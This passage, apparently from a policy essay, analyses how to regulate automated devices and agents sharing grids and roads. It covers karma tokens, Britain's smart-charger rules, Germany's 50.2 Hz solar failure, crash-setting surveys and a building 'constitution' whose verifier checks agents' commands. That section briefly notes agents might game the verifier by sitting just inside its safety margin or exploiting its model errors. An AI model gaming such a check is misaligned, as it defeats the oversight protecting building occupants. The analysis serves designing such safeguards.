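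In the main example, a highway has priority lanes that stay clear and general lanes that get congested. Every driver has a balance of karma, a token that nobody can buy or sell. Each day drivers bid karma for the priority lanes, and the highest bidders get in, up to the lanes' capacity. The winners give up the karma they bid or, in another version, the amount of the lowest winning bid. At the end of the day the system shares out the collected karma among all drivers. Someone who takes the general lanes today therefore has more karma to bid on a day when being late would be serious.

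Karma works only if drivers use it repeatedly. If the city asked drivers once how urgent their trip was, all of them would say it was extremely urgent. Elokda and colleagues cite a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 for choices among at least three outcomes. It shows that, without money, a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie and never misses a change that would help someone and harm no one amounts to picking a person at random and giving them what they want. Under karma, drivers who exaggerate today's urgency use up tokens they may need next week.

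Elokda and colleagues judge the outcome by its long-run Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together where economists usually add them. Suppose two drivers share one priority space for ten days, and each day is worth $30 to one of them and $5 to the other. Adding up the benefits would give all ten days to the first driver. If the first driver gets n days, the product of the benefits is

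30n × 5(10 − n) = 150n(10 − n)

which is largest at n = 5. The 30 and the 5 make no difference to the answer, so nobody has to compare one person's urgency with another's. When some days matter more than others, each driver can use their turns on the days that matter most to them.

Karma provably leads to the highest long-run Nash welfare in many settings, provided that drivers have reached an equilibrium, where no driver could do better by bidding differently. The proof does not establish how long real drivers would take to reach equilibrium. To bid well, a driver must weigh today's meeting against next month's, and software with access to a calendar might do this better than a person.

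*Fair Artificial Currency Incentives in Repeated Weighted Congestion Games* (Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a simpler scheme with fixed prices. In the two-road town, drivers would spend one token to use the short road and earn one for using the long road. Each driver would have to alternate and would average 45 minutes a trip. If the best split put only a quarter of the cars on the short road, using that road would cost three tokens, so drivers could use it one day in four. In general, the short road's price divided by the long road's payment equals the long road's share of the traffic divided by the short road's share.

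For two resources and an unlimited number of users, they proved that such prices bring the whole population as close as desired to the social optimum, with everyone having the same average delay. The proof covers only certain starting balances, but in simulations the system also settled from every other starting point they tried.

Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Token Economy for Fair and Efficient Dynamic Resource Allocation in Congestion Games*, removed this restriction. Their model has a finite number of users who revise their habits gradually and imperfectly. They derived whole-number tolls that steer the population to an efficient and fair allocation from any starting point. To do so, they treated a large population as a smooth average and proved that a finite one stays close to that average. Real owners may behave differently from the modelled users.

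Real owners would probably trade anyway. If a place in the fast lane is worth $20 to a rich driver and $3 to a poor one, both gain when the rich driver rents the other's account for $10. Beijing could not stop people from renting out licences attached to a physical car, and tokens on a phone are easier to pass around. An owner could also open several accounts and collect several people's share of the tokens.

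Equal turns are not always fair either. The nurse needs power in the evening far more often than the homeworker, but an equal supply of tokens would give her no more of it. Under the permit scheme, she could buy three permits for $2.40. The grid company could give her extra tokens, but it would have to find out who is on call, which is unnecessary when owners can trade permits.

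## Writing rules for how a device must behave

Under a toll, a tariff or a permit market, the owner's device works out its own response. A behavioural mandate builds part of the response into every device before it is sold, along with any mistakes in the rule. The mandate works even if owners have never heard of it, which matters for home chargers because fewer than one in twenty Californian households accepted money to let someone else control their charging.

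### What a rule can require

A regulator can require an ability, set a default or impose a limit. An ability is something the device must be able to do, such as slow down when it receives a signal, and it changes nothing until somebody sends the signal. A default is what the device does unless its owner chooses otherwise. A limit applies whatever the owner wants, which gives the regulator the most certainty but is hard on people with unusual needs, such as a nurse who gets called out at night.

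The regulator also has to decide who is responsible. It is usually easier to regulate makers or sellers than owners, because there are millions of owners and they can change only the settings, while far fewer makers decide how the device works. Someone has to check that devices comply. There should also be a way to change devices after sale, because a charger can stay on a wall for ten years or more.

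### Britain's chargers

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* set required abilities, defaults and limits for home and workplace chargers in Britain. Most of the rules took effect in June 2022.

| What the charger must do | Kind of rule | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Receive signals and change its charging speed or hours in response | Ability | Override the change |
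| Charge outside 8–11 a.m. and 4–10 p.m. on weekdays | Default | Accept, change or remove the preset hours |
| Wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before starting or changing speed | Default | Cancel the wait each time |
| Block an override that could endanger someone | Limit | Nothing |

At first use, the charger must offer the owner a choice about the preset hours. A charger sold with a managed-charging contract can follow the contract instead. Every charger must keep working if its internet connection fails and keep its smart functions if the owner changes electricity supplier.

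If every maker preset charging to start at 10 p.m., when the weekday peak ends, demand would surge just as it does under a time-of-use tariff. The random delay is meant to prevent such secondary peaks, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024).

### What a random delay does

Suppose a million chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, are all due to start at ten o'clock. Each one picks a delay at random, to the nearest second. The table shows how much load they add to the national grid. The last row matters because the rules also require chargers to accept a remote command that extends the longest delay to 1,800 seconds.

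| Longest delay | Load added in the first second | In the first minute | In the first half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,000 MW | 7,000 MW | 7,000 MW |
| 600 seconds | 12 MW | 700 MW | 7,000 MW |
| 1,800 seconds | 4 MW | 233 MW | 7,000 MW |

A grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. Operators design continental Europe's grid, which is several times larger than Britain's, to withstand a sudden imbalance of 3,000 megawatts, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. A jump of 7,000 megawatts would be more than twice that. Spread over ten minutes, the increase is still steep, but operators who expect it can have power stations ready. The delay averages five minutes, and the owner is usually asleep.

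The delay barely relieves a street's transformer. In the earlier example, ten cars on one street each need three hours of charging. With a ten-minute delay, all ten are charging from 10:10 p.m. until 1 a.m., and the load still reaches 70 kilowatts. With the half-hour delay, all ten still charge at once for at least two and a half hours.

To lower that peak, the longest delay has to exceed the charging time. If each charger waited a random time of up to five hours, every car would still be fully charged by 6 a.m. Between 1 and 3 a.m., the busiest period, an average of six cars would be charging, drawing 42 kilowatts. If the transformer has 60 kilowatts to spare, enough for eight cars, the chance of an overload at any given moment in that period is about one in twenty. But a delay that long can inconvenience an owner who needs the car during the night.

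### What owners do with the settings

The best evidence on how owners treat these defaults comes from the interviews and focus groups in the official evaluation. Owners who did not use the smart features rarely overrode them. Most paid them no attention. Many did not know their charger was smart, and one asked the interviewer, "Does it mean the charger has an app?" Many also never went back to the settings after the first day.

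Defaults depend on this kind of inertia, so the finding is mildly encouraging. It does not show how many chargers still follow the preset hours, because the researchers chose a varied group of people instead of a random sample. An owner who ignores the settings today may have removed the hours during installation, or an app for a cheap night tariff may have replaced them. The rules require every charger to record how much electricity it uses and for how long. A large sample of charging logs that also included the time of day would be a better way than interviews to measure how many chargers keep the preset hours.

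Requiring a device to be capable of something can also lead companies to do more than the law demands. In *Smart charge point regulations explained*, the charger maker myenergi tells customers that it will enrol their device in a service that changes the charging speed when the grid is under strain. It cites the 2021 rules, but these require only that the charger can do this and that the owner can override it. Customers normally get at least 24 hours' notice and can opt out of each event. Unlike an electricity supplier, a maker can enrol its connected chargers without first finding out which homes have one.

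### Who checks, and what may change

Sellers certify their own products. They must supply a signed statement that the charger complies, hold a technical file to support it and keep a register of sales for ten years. *Regulations*, the UK government's guidance for sellers, also counts hiring out or giving away a charger in the course of business as a sale, but excludes second-hand sales between private individuals.

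The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) can order a recall or impose a penalty of up to £10,000 per charger, as it explains in *Electric vehicle smart charge points regulations* (2024). That is many times the price of a typical home charger, so paying it is not a cheap alternative to complying. OPSS can also accept a firm's written commitment to fix a problem by a set date, and some firms have kept selling non-compliant chargers in the meantime.

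In early 2023, makers reported that over 90% of the models on sale had the required features, apart from the security ones. The evaluation did not verify those reports. The Department for Transport's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 Regulatory Report* (2025) repeats the 90% figure to Parliament without mentioning that it was unverified.

In December 2025 the UK government proposed replacing the 2021 rules with a single set that also covers electric heating and home batteries. Its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) gives late 2026 as the expected start for most changes for chargers and the end of 2027 for the rules for other devices. The draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would make manufacturers and importers responsible instead of sellers. A manufacturer with reason to believe a product breaks the rules would have to fix it, withdraw it from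 sale or recall it.

The draft also says that if an owner cancels the random delay, it will apply again the next time the device is used. Makers object to this, and BEAMA, a trade association, asks for a permanent override in its *SSES ESA Consultation Response Covering Letter*. It points out that drivers who plug in and charge immediately already start at random times. A delay could also waste solar power when a car is charging from the owner's panels.

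Chargers need a random delay when a clock, a price or a remote signal could start many of them at once, but not when a driver gets home and plugs in. The government's consultation document describes the delay as applying where such herding is a risk, which is more sensible than the draft's wording.

Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, is concerned about how extending the rules to heating would affect people who need predictable warmth or struggle with complicated controls. The draft partly addresses this by applying preset hours only to functions that do not directly provide heating or hot water on demand.

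### The 50.2 hertz problem

Germany found that a rule can become dangerous when very many devices obey it at once. The current in Europe's electricity grid completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz). This frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use, and falls when they supply less.

German rules used to require small generators on local networks, including rooftop solar panels, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Such settings were a safety measure. If a fault cuts a neighbourhood off from the main grid, its solar panels could keep the wires live and electrocute someone repairing them. An abnormal frequency suggests that the neighbourhood has been cut off. The rule did little harm while solar power was rare.

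By 2011 solar panels supplied more than 3.5% of Germany's electricity, and far more at noon on a sunny day. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a joint study by German network operators and the solar industry, examined the danger and proposed a repair programme for about 315,000 systems with a total capacity of 9 gigawatts. At three quarters of their capacity, roughly the worst case in ENTSO-E's study, these systems would produce nearly 7 gigawatts, more than twice the sudden loss that the European grid can withstand.

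ENTSO-E simulated what would happen if the grid's frequency reached the 50.2 hertz threshold. In one case, demand is low, the sun is strong and the frequency is already 50.1 hertz, about as high as it was in normal operation one midday in May 2012. The grid then loses 2,000 megawatts of demand, as it could if the cable carrying power from France to Britain failed. The frequency passes 50.2 hertz, and small generators producing 6,253 megawatts switch off together.

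The grid now has far too little power instead of slightly too much. As the frequency falls, other small generators reach their lower limits and disconnect, including more than 5,000 megawatts of capacity at 49.5 hertz. Just below 49 hertz, which the frequency reaches in less than a minute, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid.

That simulation assumed that Germany and Italy had finished their planned repairs. Until they did, ENTSO-E expected that on a day with high solar and wind output, even the first round of cutting off customers would not stop the collapse. The cascade never happened, but ENTSO-E had checked its model against recordings of real disturbances, and the frequency was deviating from 50 hertz more often. It was off by more than 0.075 hertz for 36.6 hours in 2012, up from 28.5 hours in 2011.

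A laboratory test of one solar installation would have found nothing wrong, because each installation did what the rule required. The danger appears only when many devices follow the same rule at once. A regulator should therefore simulate a large population of devices before it approves a rule, and repeat the simulation as the number of devices grows.

### Repairing the rule

For new systems, Germany replaced the switch with a slope. Since 2012 they have had to reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Under the German standard, output falls by 40% for each hertz above 50.2:

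reduction = 0.4 × (f − 50.2) × output when the frequency passed 50.2

where f is the frequency in hertz. Many older systems could only switch on or off, so the repair gave different types different thresholds. Each one still disconnects abruptly, but it no longer does so at the same moment as all the others. The last column of the table shows a simple version, with ten equal groups that disconnect at 50.3, 50.4 and so on up to 51.2 hertz.

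| Frequency | Output lost if all disconnect at 50.2 | Output lost with gradual reduction | Output lost with ten spread-out thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.25 Hz | 9,000 MW | 180 MW | 0 |
| 50.5 Hz | 9,000 MW | 1,080 MW | 2,700 MW |
| 51 Hz | 9,000 MW | 2,880 MW | 7,200 MW |

Either repair reduces output in proportion to the problem, so the frequency can settle before much power is lost. Spreading the thresholds works like the charger's random delay, but it separates devices by frequency instead of time.

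Devices that have switched off must also reconnect without causing a new surge. German solar systems now wait until the grid has been stable for at least a minute and then increase their output by 10% of capacity per minute, according to pv Europe's *Fact check*. The article mostly presents the solar industry's view that the risk of a blackout is very low. It reports that gradual reductions in output have helped steady the grid's frequency during real disturbances.

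The 2011 study estimated that repairing the existing systems would cost €65 million to €175 million, or about €200 to €560 each. Most needed a visit from a technician, because remote updates were often possible only on systems well above 100 kilowatts. The work was supposed to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month. By 2014 about half of the systems had been repaired, according to pv magazine, which puts the total at 400,000. It attributes the delays to the number of people who had to cooperate, including network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt.

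ENTSO-E calculated that after the German and Italian repair programmes, 8,182 megawatts of small generators across continental Europe would still disconnect if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, above the safe maximum of about 6,000 megawatts. It proposed dividing that maximum among countries in proportion to the capacity each had at risk before any repairs, so that countries that had acted early would not lose out.

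Britain's chargers should be easier to correct, because a remote command can lengthen their random delay. But someone who can adjust a million chargers can also make them all start at once, by mistake or on purpose, so the British rules include security requirements. In August 2026 the government settled another part of its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, a licence for companies that control household devices remotely. Applications are due to open in March 2027, and the licence is due to become compulsory a year later.

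### Slower charging in return for lower fees

Germany has since introduced a limit that does protect local cables. Section 14a of its Energy Industry Act covers new private chargers, heat pumps, air conditioners and home batteries that can draw more than 4.2 kilowatts. Under rules in force since January 2024, the local grid company cannot use a full network as a reason to refuse to connect such a device. In exchange, it can temporarily reduce the device's power to prevent an overload, though normally not below 4.2 kilowatts. The rest of the home's electricity is unaffected.

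Owners cannot opt out, but they pay lower network fees. They can choose a flat discount, which the Federal Network Agency put at roughly €110 to €190 a year, or 60% off the network charge for each kilowatt-hour the device uses. Since April 2025, owners with the flat discount have also been able to choose network charges that vary with the time of day, which gives them a reason to avoid busy hours before the company has to intervene.

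On the street with ten cars, throttling every charger from 7 kilowatts to 4.2 lowers the load from 70 kilowatts to 42. Each car then needs five hours to charge instead of three, but is still full well before morning. Unlike a ten-minute delay, the limit keeps the load within the transformer's 50 kilowatts of spare capacity, and nobody has to persuade the neighbours to join a scheme. The transformer can supply eleven throttled chargers but not twelve, so the company has to strengthen the network when the street gets a twelfth car.

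Throttling a device remotely requires a smart meter and a control unit, which few German homes had when the rule took effect. The rule's first years therefore offer little evidence on how often companies will need to throttle devices or how owners will react. Where this equipment is missing, a company must still connect a heat pump immediately but cannot throttle it if the local grid is overloaded.

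### Where a rule does better than a price

Prices work too slowly to enforce some physical limits. In ENTSO-E's simulation, the first generators disconnect within seconds, long before a new price could reach every device and change its behaviour. A device can measure the grid's frequency itself and respond at once, but only if someone has programmed the response in advance.

A rule is also better than a price when compliance costs very little, because using a price instead would save little. Suppose a five-minute delay costs the homeworker one cent and the nurse four cents. Even a perfect price could save them at most five cents in total, which would barely cover the cost of billing them. The same applies to a solar power system that reduces its output for a few minutes a year.

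Compliance is cheapest when the rule is right before devices leave the factory. Programming a gradual response into a new solar power system costs almost nothing, whereas Germany had to spend hundreds of euros on each system it repaired.

A rule is harder to justify the more owners differ. A compulsory five-hour delay would barely inconvenience the homeworker but might leave the nurse stranded. Letting owners override it would protect her, but people who merely prefer not to wait could also skip the delay. A small fee for each override would deter most of them.

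Preset hours are also less suited to a rule than random delays are, because the best hours change. Britain's peak hours are written into law, and the 2026 draft keeps the 2021 hours. If millions of cars move to charging at night, or solar power makes morning electricity cheap, those hours will no longer match when the grid is under strain. A tariff can change with these conditions, and an owner on such a tariff can set the charger to follow it. Owners who ignore the settings will keep the old hours until someone updates the charger.

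## Requiring an agent to pursue the common good

An objective mandate sets the aim and lets the software choose the actions. For example, the law might require a charger to have the car ready on time at the lowest total cost to everyone on the grid. The charger would work out its hours each night, whereas preset hours go out of date because they fix what the charger does.

An agent's aim is harder to check than its actions. A charger preset to start at 6 p.m. breaks Britain's rule on preset hours, but when a charger is required to serve the grid, a 6 p.m. start doesn't by itself show whether it is complying.

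Like a toll, an objective mandate for cars depends on an estimate of the delay curve, which somebody has to supply to the software.

### When only some cars obey

In the two-road town, selfish cars make every trip last an hour, while the best split averages 45 minutes. Suppose the law applies only to new cars, which are a quarter of the total. The other three quarters all take the short road, where the drive lasts 45 minutes. An obeying car that joined them would add an hour and a half to the town's total travel time, so it takes the long road and adds only an hour. The average trip is then

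0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.8125 hours

or just under 49 minutes. The law has captured three quarters of the possible gain, but none of it goes to the owners who obey. They still travel for an hour, and any of them could save 15 minutes a day by switching to selfish software.

| Share of cars that obey | Average trip, all cars (minutes) | Average trip, obeying cars | Trip in any other car | Average saving from switching software |
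|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.6 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 25% | 48.8 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 50% | 45 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 45 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 100% | 45 | 45 | – | 15 |

The town first reaches its best result when half the cars obey, so it can tolerate disobedience by up to half its cars. Owners also have the most to gain from switching at that point. Above that share, obeying cars can take turns on the short road, so each gives up less. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) examines how much selfish routing larger road networks can tolerate.

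A weaker law could require every car to give other people's delay half the weight of its owner's. Two thirds of the cars would then take the short road, and the average trip would last 46.7 minutes. An owner on the long road would travel 20 minutes longer than a neighbour on the short one, instead of 30.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

Most research on whether people would accept a car that serves the common good is about crashes. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. Most questions concerned a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

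In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, of 451 people, only 23% approved of the sacrifice if it would save a single pedestrian.

Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. The third survey asked 259 people to imagine riding with a family member and to rate how likely they were to buy the car, out of 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that minimises deaths and 50 for one that protects its passengers. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different kinds of programming. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people, but 33 as a car to buy.

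Legal compulsion was unpopular too. Among 376 people in the fifth survey, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a car whose crash programming the government had regulated. The median likelihood was 21, compared with 59 for an unregulated car.

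Respondents earned 25 cents each and had never owned a car of this kind, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion on such a new subject might change. A commentary, also called *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that the scenarios gave people only partial information and that the purchase questions do not fully measure their willingness to buy.

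Later findings conflict on how selfish buyers would be. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* again found a significant difference between the design people favour and the car they intend to buy. But in an experiment reported in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, most people favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they imagined being that passenger. Real driving involves small risks more often than certain death, and in a representative German survey, Krügel found people willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

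Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. Given a free choice, 46% of the British respondents preferred to buy a car that saves the most lives, and 23% preferred one that saves its occupants. In Japan, 57% preferred a car that saves pedestrians. But when the British respondents imagined a young relative as a frequent passenger, 57% chose the car that saves its occupants. Whether people would buy the car they favour in principle seems to depend on whom they picture in it.

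Both groups disliked having no choice. Before hearing about particular settings, the British respondents rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car at 5.1 out of 7. If every car had to have the same setting, the rating fell to between 3.6 and 4.1, depending on the setting. In Japan it fell from 5.7 to between 4.1 and 4.8. The evidence that compulsion deters buyers is therefore more consistent than the evidence that they would choose a selfish car.

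None of these surveys covered traffic. Most owners would never experience a crash that tested their car's priorities, but a car that serves the whole town adds a few minutes to its owner's trip on many mornings. This delay is much less frightening than the prospect of a crash, but much easier to notice.

### Who should choose the setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2016 that the law should impose one crash setting on every car, because free choice creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a town has a million people, who each own a car, and 100 unavoidable crashes a year. In each crash, the car can kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of those positions. The table shows an owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

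| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises deaths | 100 | 400 |
| Owner's car protects its passenger | 0 | 300 |

Whatever cars other people choose, an owner is safer in one that protects its passenger. If everyone chooses that car, each person's risk is 300 in a million, compared with 100 if every car minimised deaths. If people are equally exposed to these risks, a law that makes every car minimise deaths is therefore in everybody's interest, even though it might one day require a car to sacrifice its owner. Someone who drives everywhere and rarely walks benefits less from the law and may be worse off under it.

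*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) makes a legal case for letting passengers choose how an autonomous car weighs their lives against other people's. A human driver who kills somebody by staying on course to save their own life can plead necessity. A programmer who makes the same decision in advance is in no danger, so many legal systems might not accept the plea. The paper therefore proposes a control with altruistic, impartial and egoistic settings. A passenger who chose the egoistic setting might escape punishment but could still owe damages.

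They also describe a version that slides between the settings and takes account of risk. If x is the weight the passenger gives to their own life and 1 − x the weight given to a stranger's, the car compares

x · (chance that swerving kills the passenger) with (1 − x) · (chance that staying on course kills the stranger)

and does whatever has the lower figure. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the stranger. The figures are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If the stranger's risk were 70%, the second figure would be 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although an impartial car would still swerve.

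Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for cars on the egoistic setting, which could solve Gogoll and Müller's problem without a mandate. In the town above, every million cars on this setting would kill an expected 300 pedestrians a year. If each death costs $6 million, the insurer should charge each owner an extra $1,800 a year. The setting lowers the owner's risk of death by only 100 in a million, which is worth $600 at the same value per death, so most owners would choose the impartial setting. Real crashes of this kind are far rarer, so both figures would be much smaller. This would work only if the insurer knew which setting each car was using.

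*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* takes a third position, rejecting both compulsory and personal settings. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, the subject of *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars*, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above property and forbids it to weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. The act specifies what the software must protect but not which manoeuvre it must choose, so it does mandate an objective, though only for accidents.

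### The case for an objective mandate

Supporters of a broader mandate can argue that it can cover harms that nobody can price, including ones lawmakers never thought of. A car that stops to let its owner out may block a bus, a wheelchair ramp or an ambulance. No regulator could list and meter every such case, but a car required to pursue the common good could detect that it was in the way and drive on.

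However, many harms that are hard to price are just as hard to include in an agent's aim. If nobody has estimated how much harm a blocked bus causes, the car's software cannot weigh that harm against its owner's convenience. Contissa and colleagues' formula contains an exchange rate between lives even though no money changes hands. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that a car can detect on the spot and the regulator cannot, provided that somebody has programmed the car with how much those harms matter.

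An engineer can make routing software account for strangers' delays by adding them to the quantity it minimises, whereas a city can't order human drivers to care about them. *The Green Choice* (2019) notes that altruistic self-driving cars could greatly reduce average delay, but suggests that planners can't count on altruism.

Someone must first define the common good that the agent is to pursue. If the law defines it by the travel time of vehicles, a full bus matters no more than an empty car. If the law instead gives every person's time equal weight, a nurse on an emergency call takes the long road as often as anyone else, whereas under a toll she could pay to take the short one. Giving urgent trips more weight would help her, but it would also give every owner a reason to claim an emergency.

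The regulator must then verify the aim. It could read the code of a simple route planner, but a program that has learned from data may have no line of code that specifies its aim, and inspectors would have to infer it from what the car does. In the two-road town, when traffic is split evenly, one more car adds an hour to total travel time on either road. A compliant car has no reason to prefer one, so suppose the law requires it to pick at random. A selfish car takes the short road every day. After ten days, about one compliant car in a thousand would have done the same by chance, and after twenty days about one in a million. The regulator could catch cheats within a month of working days, but it would need a record of every car's route. It would also in effect be enforcing a behavioural mandate that each car take the long road half the time.

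The remaining argument for a mandate is that one software rule reaches every unit, which is an advantage over persuading millions of drivers. But so does any mistake in the rule, as Germany found with its solar panels. Owners can still replace the agent. Buyers of Tesla's Cybercab would find it hard to change the software, but they can choose a different make. Carmakers compete for those buyers, so each has a reason to interpret a vague aim in its customers' favour.

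Some people may also refuse to buy a self-driving car if its crash setting is compulsory. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people a year and self-driving cars would prevent 90% of those deaths. If 75% of drivers switch when they can choose the setting, 325 people die each year, 250 of them because of human drivers. If only 55% switch under a compulsory setting, 505 die. Even a perfect crash setting could save only the 75 people whom self-driving cars would kill under free choice, so it could not make up for the lost buyers. The assumed fall is a little smaller than the one Takaguchi and colleagues found in Britain, where the share likely to buy dropped from 74% to 47% for cars that had to save their occupants. A compulsory routing aim would have a similar effect if it put people off a safer car. The objection weakens once nearly everyone has a self-driving car, and Takaguchi and colleagues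 suggest offering a choice at first and fixing one setting later.

### Lower tolls for cars that obey

A city could instead offer owners a financial incentive to let their cars serve the common good. Mansourianfar, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Joint routing and pricing control in congested mixed autonomy networks*, call it unrealistic to expect owners to give up control of their cars' routes without getting something in return. In their scheme, a self-driving car pays no toll in the city centre if a central agency chooses its route to minimise total travel time. Human drivers choose their own routes and pay by distance, at a rate that rises when the centre is crowded.

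They tested it in a simulation of Melbourne's morning traffic. The table shows average times in the centre, in minutes, with the toll converted into minutes at their assumed value of $15 an hour.

| Share of cars that obey | Obeying car's trip | Paying car's trip | Average toll, in minutes | Paying car's trip plus toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.5 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 7.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
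| 60% | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 11.5 |
| 80% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 13.6 |

Cars that obey the mandate are slower, but once the toll is included, their owners are better off whatever share of cars obey. This corrects the problem in the two-road town, where owners of obeying cars gained by switching software.

The incentive may be too strong. The advantage of obeying grows as more cars join, because the toll has to rise to keep the remaining drivers out. If everyone joined, nobody would pay, and the average trip in the centre would take 7.6 minutes. With an ordinary toll on all cars, the trip takes 6.1 minutes plus a toll worth one minute. Traffic across the wider network improves as more cars obey, so Mansourianfar and colleagues judge a share of 40% to 60% to be best. However, they set the share themselves and did not model who would join. If every owner valued time at $15 an hour, nothing in the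 table suggests that the share would stop at 60%. Owners who value time more highly would limit the share, since at 40% anyone who values time at more than about $22 an hour would rather pay.

A discount could be easier to control than a full exemption. Mansourianfar, Gu and Saberi simulated several discount rates in Melbourne and let travellers choose between modes of transport (*Joint Routing and Pricing Control in Bimodal Mixed Autonomy Networks*, 2024). In *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2021), a ride-hailing company learns its passengers' preferences and sets a different price for each route, so that some passengers knowingly agree to a slower trip.

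All of this work is theory or simulation. The closest arrangement tried with real owners is managed charging, which few of the Californian households joined even for $40 a month. The toll exemption in Melbourne would be worth 39 cents a trip when a fifth of cars comply, so getting enough owners to start may be harder than stopping too many from joining.

### Steering the choice of agent

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening when owners choose which agent to use. A mediator, such as a trading platform, would restrict the available agents, pay for or recommend certain choices, or control what owners know. The agents would still serve their owners, and the owners would still make the final choice.

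In one hypothetical example, two companies use AI agents to negotiate a contract. Each can pick a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second company can add a tool that looks up market prices and improves its bargaining position. Without intervention, both pick cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first company earns 4.62 and the second 3.85, raising the total from 7.80 to 8.47. The second company earns slightly less than before, so it would not agree to the ban without compensation.

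A promised payment can work even if the mediator never has to make it. Suppose the companies must use the same message format but prefer different ones. Matching on ordinary language is worth 5 to the first company and 3 to the second, matching on a structured format is worth 3 and 5, and each loses 2 if they mismatch. The platform promises a bonus of 8 to any company that uses ordinary language when the other does not. Ordinary language is then the better choice for each company whatever the other does, so both use it and the platform owes nothing.

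Madmon and Tennenholtz also used records of 13 language models bargaining with each other. If two owners each picked the model that served them best, restricting both to Google's Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by 11%. The platform would also have to remove one outdated Gemini model, because leaving it on the list could produce a worse result than no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for owners who follow the advice, would raise the combined payoff by 30%, and the vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original combined payoff. The records come from a benchmark, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covers. Madmon and Tennenholtz call for tests in real systems.

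A mediator needs control over something that owners want, such as access to a marketplace. It may also have its own interests. For example, a platform that sells AI models could ban its competitors' products and claim that this benefits everyone.

### A constitution for a building

Ghoroghi proposes a shared constitution that would bind every agent in a building, whoever made the agent and whatever its aims. A separate program, called a verifier, would check each command before it reached the equipment. The most important rules would be harder to change than the rest. Ghoroghi argues that "no polity has ever relied on good character alone" and regards these external checks as complementary to Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method that shapes one model's dispositions.

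The main example is an office on a hot afternoon. The grid's agent offers to pay for a cut of 120 kilowatts between two and four o'clock. The building operator's agent proposes to cut cooling by 150 kilowatts, because a larger cut earns more. The verifier predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5°C, or 28.7°C with the margin of error. The constitution sets an absolute limit of 28°C to protect occupants who have no part in the deal, so the verifier blocks the command. The operator's agent then offers to cool the building beforehand and cut exactly 120 kilowatts. The predicted peak falls to 26.7°C, or 27.9°C with the margin, and the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

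The operator's agent pursued only the payment throughout, and the occupants were still protected. But the verifier now has to be right. If it wrongly allows a command, thermometers will show the mistake. If it wrongly blocks one, nobody can measure what would have happened, so Ghoroghi would have auditors replay the command on a more detailed model. Agents may also learn to submit plans that sit just inside the margin, or find conditions in which the verifier's model is wrong. Ghoroghi suggests limiting how often agents can revise a plan and penalising those whose results are repeatedly near the edge of the margin. A false temperature reading could defeat the system without changing any rules, so the sensors would also need authentication.

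The office is hypothetical, and Ghoroghi presents the constitution as a research programme that has not yet been tried in an occupied building. The constitution suits a building because one control system can stand between the agents and the equipment. On a public road, each car controls its own wheels, so a city that wanted a verifier would have to get every manufacturer to install one.

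## Keeping owners from gaming the scheme

An owner who can't change an agent's aim can still feed it false information, such as a false claim of urgency. Any scheme that relies on owners' reports has the same weakness. Many people report honestly even when lying would benefit them, but a program that searches for the answer that best serves its owner will find the lie even if nobody decided to cheat.

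A scheme is incentive compatible if each participant does best by reporting the truth. In the strict version, which Novikov sets out formally, this holds whatever the others report. In a weaker version, truth is best only on average, and only for participants with correct beliefs about the others.

### Paying for what the others lose

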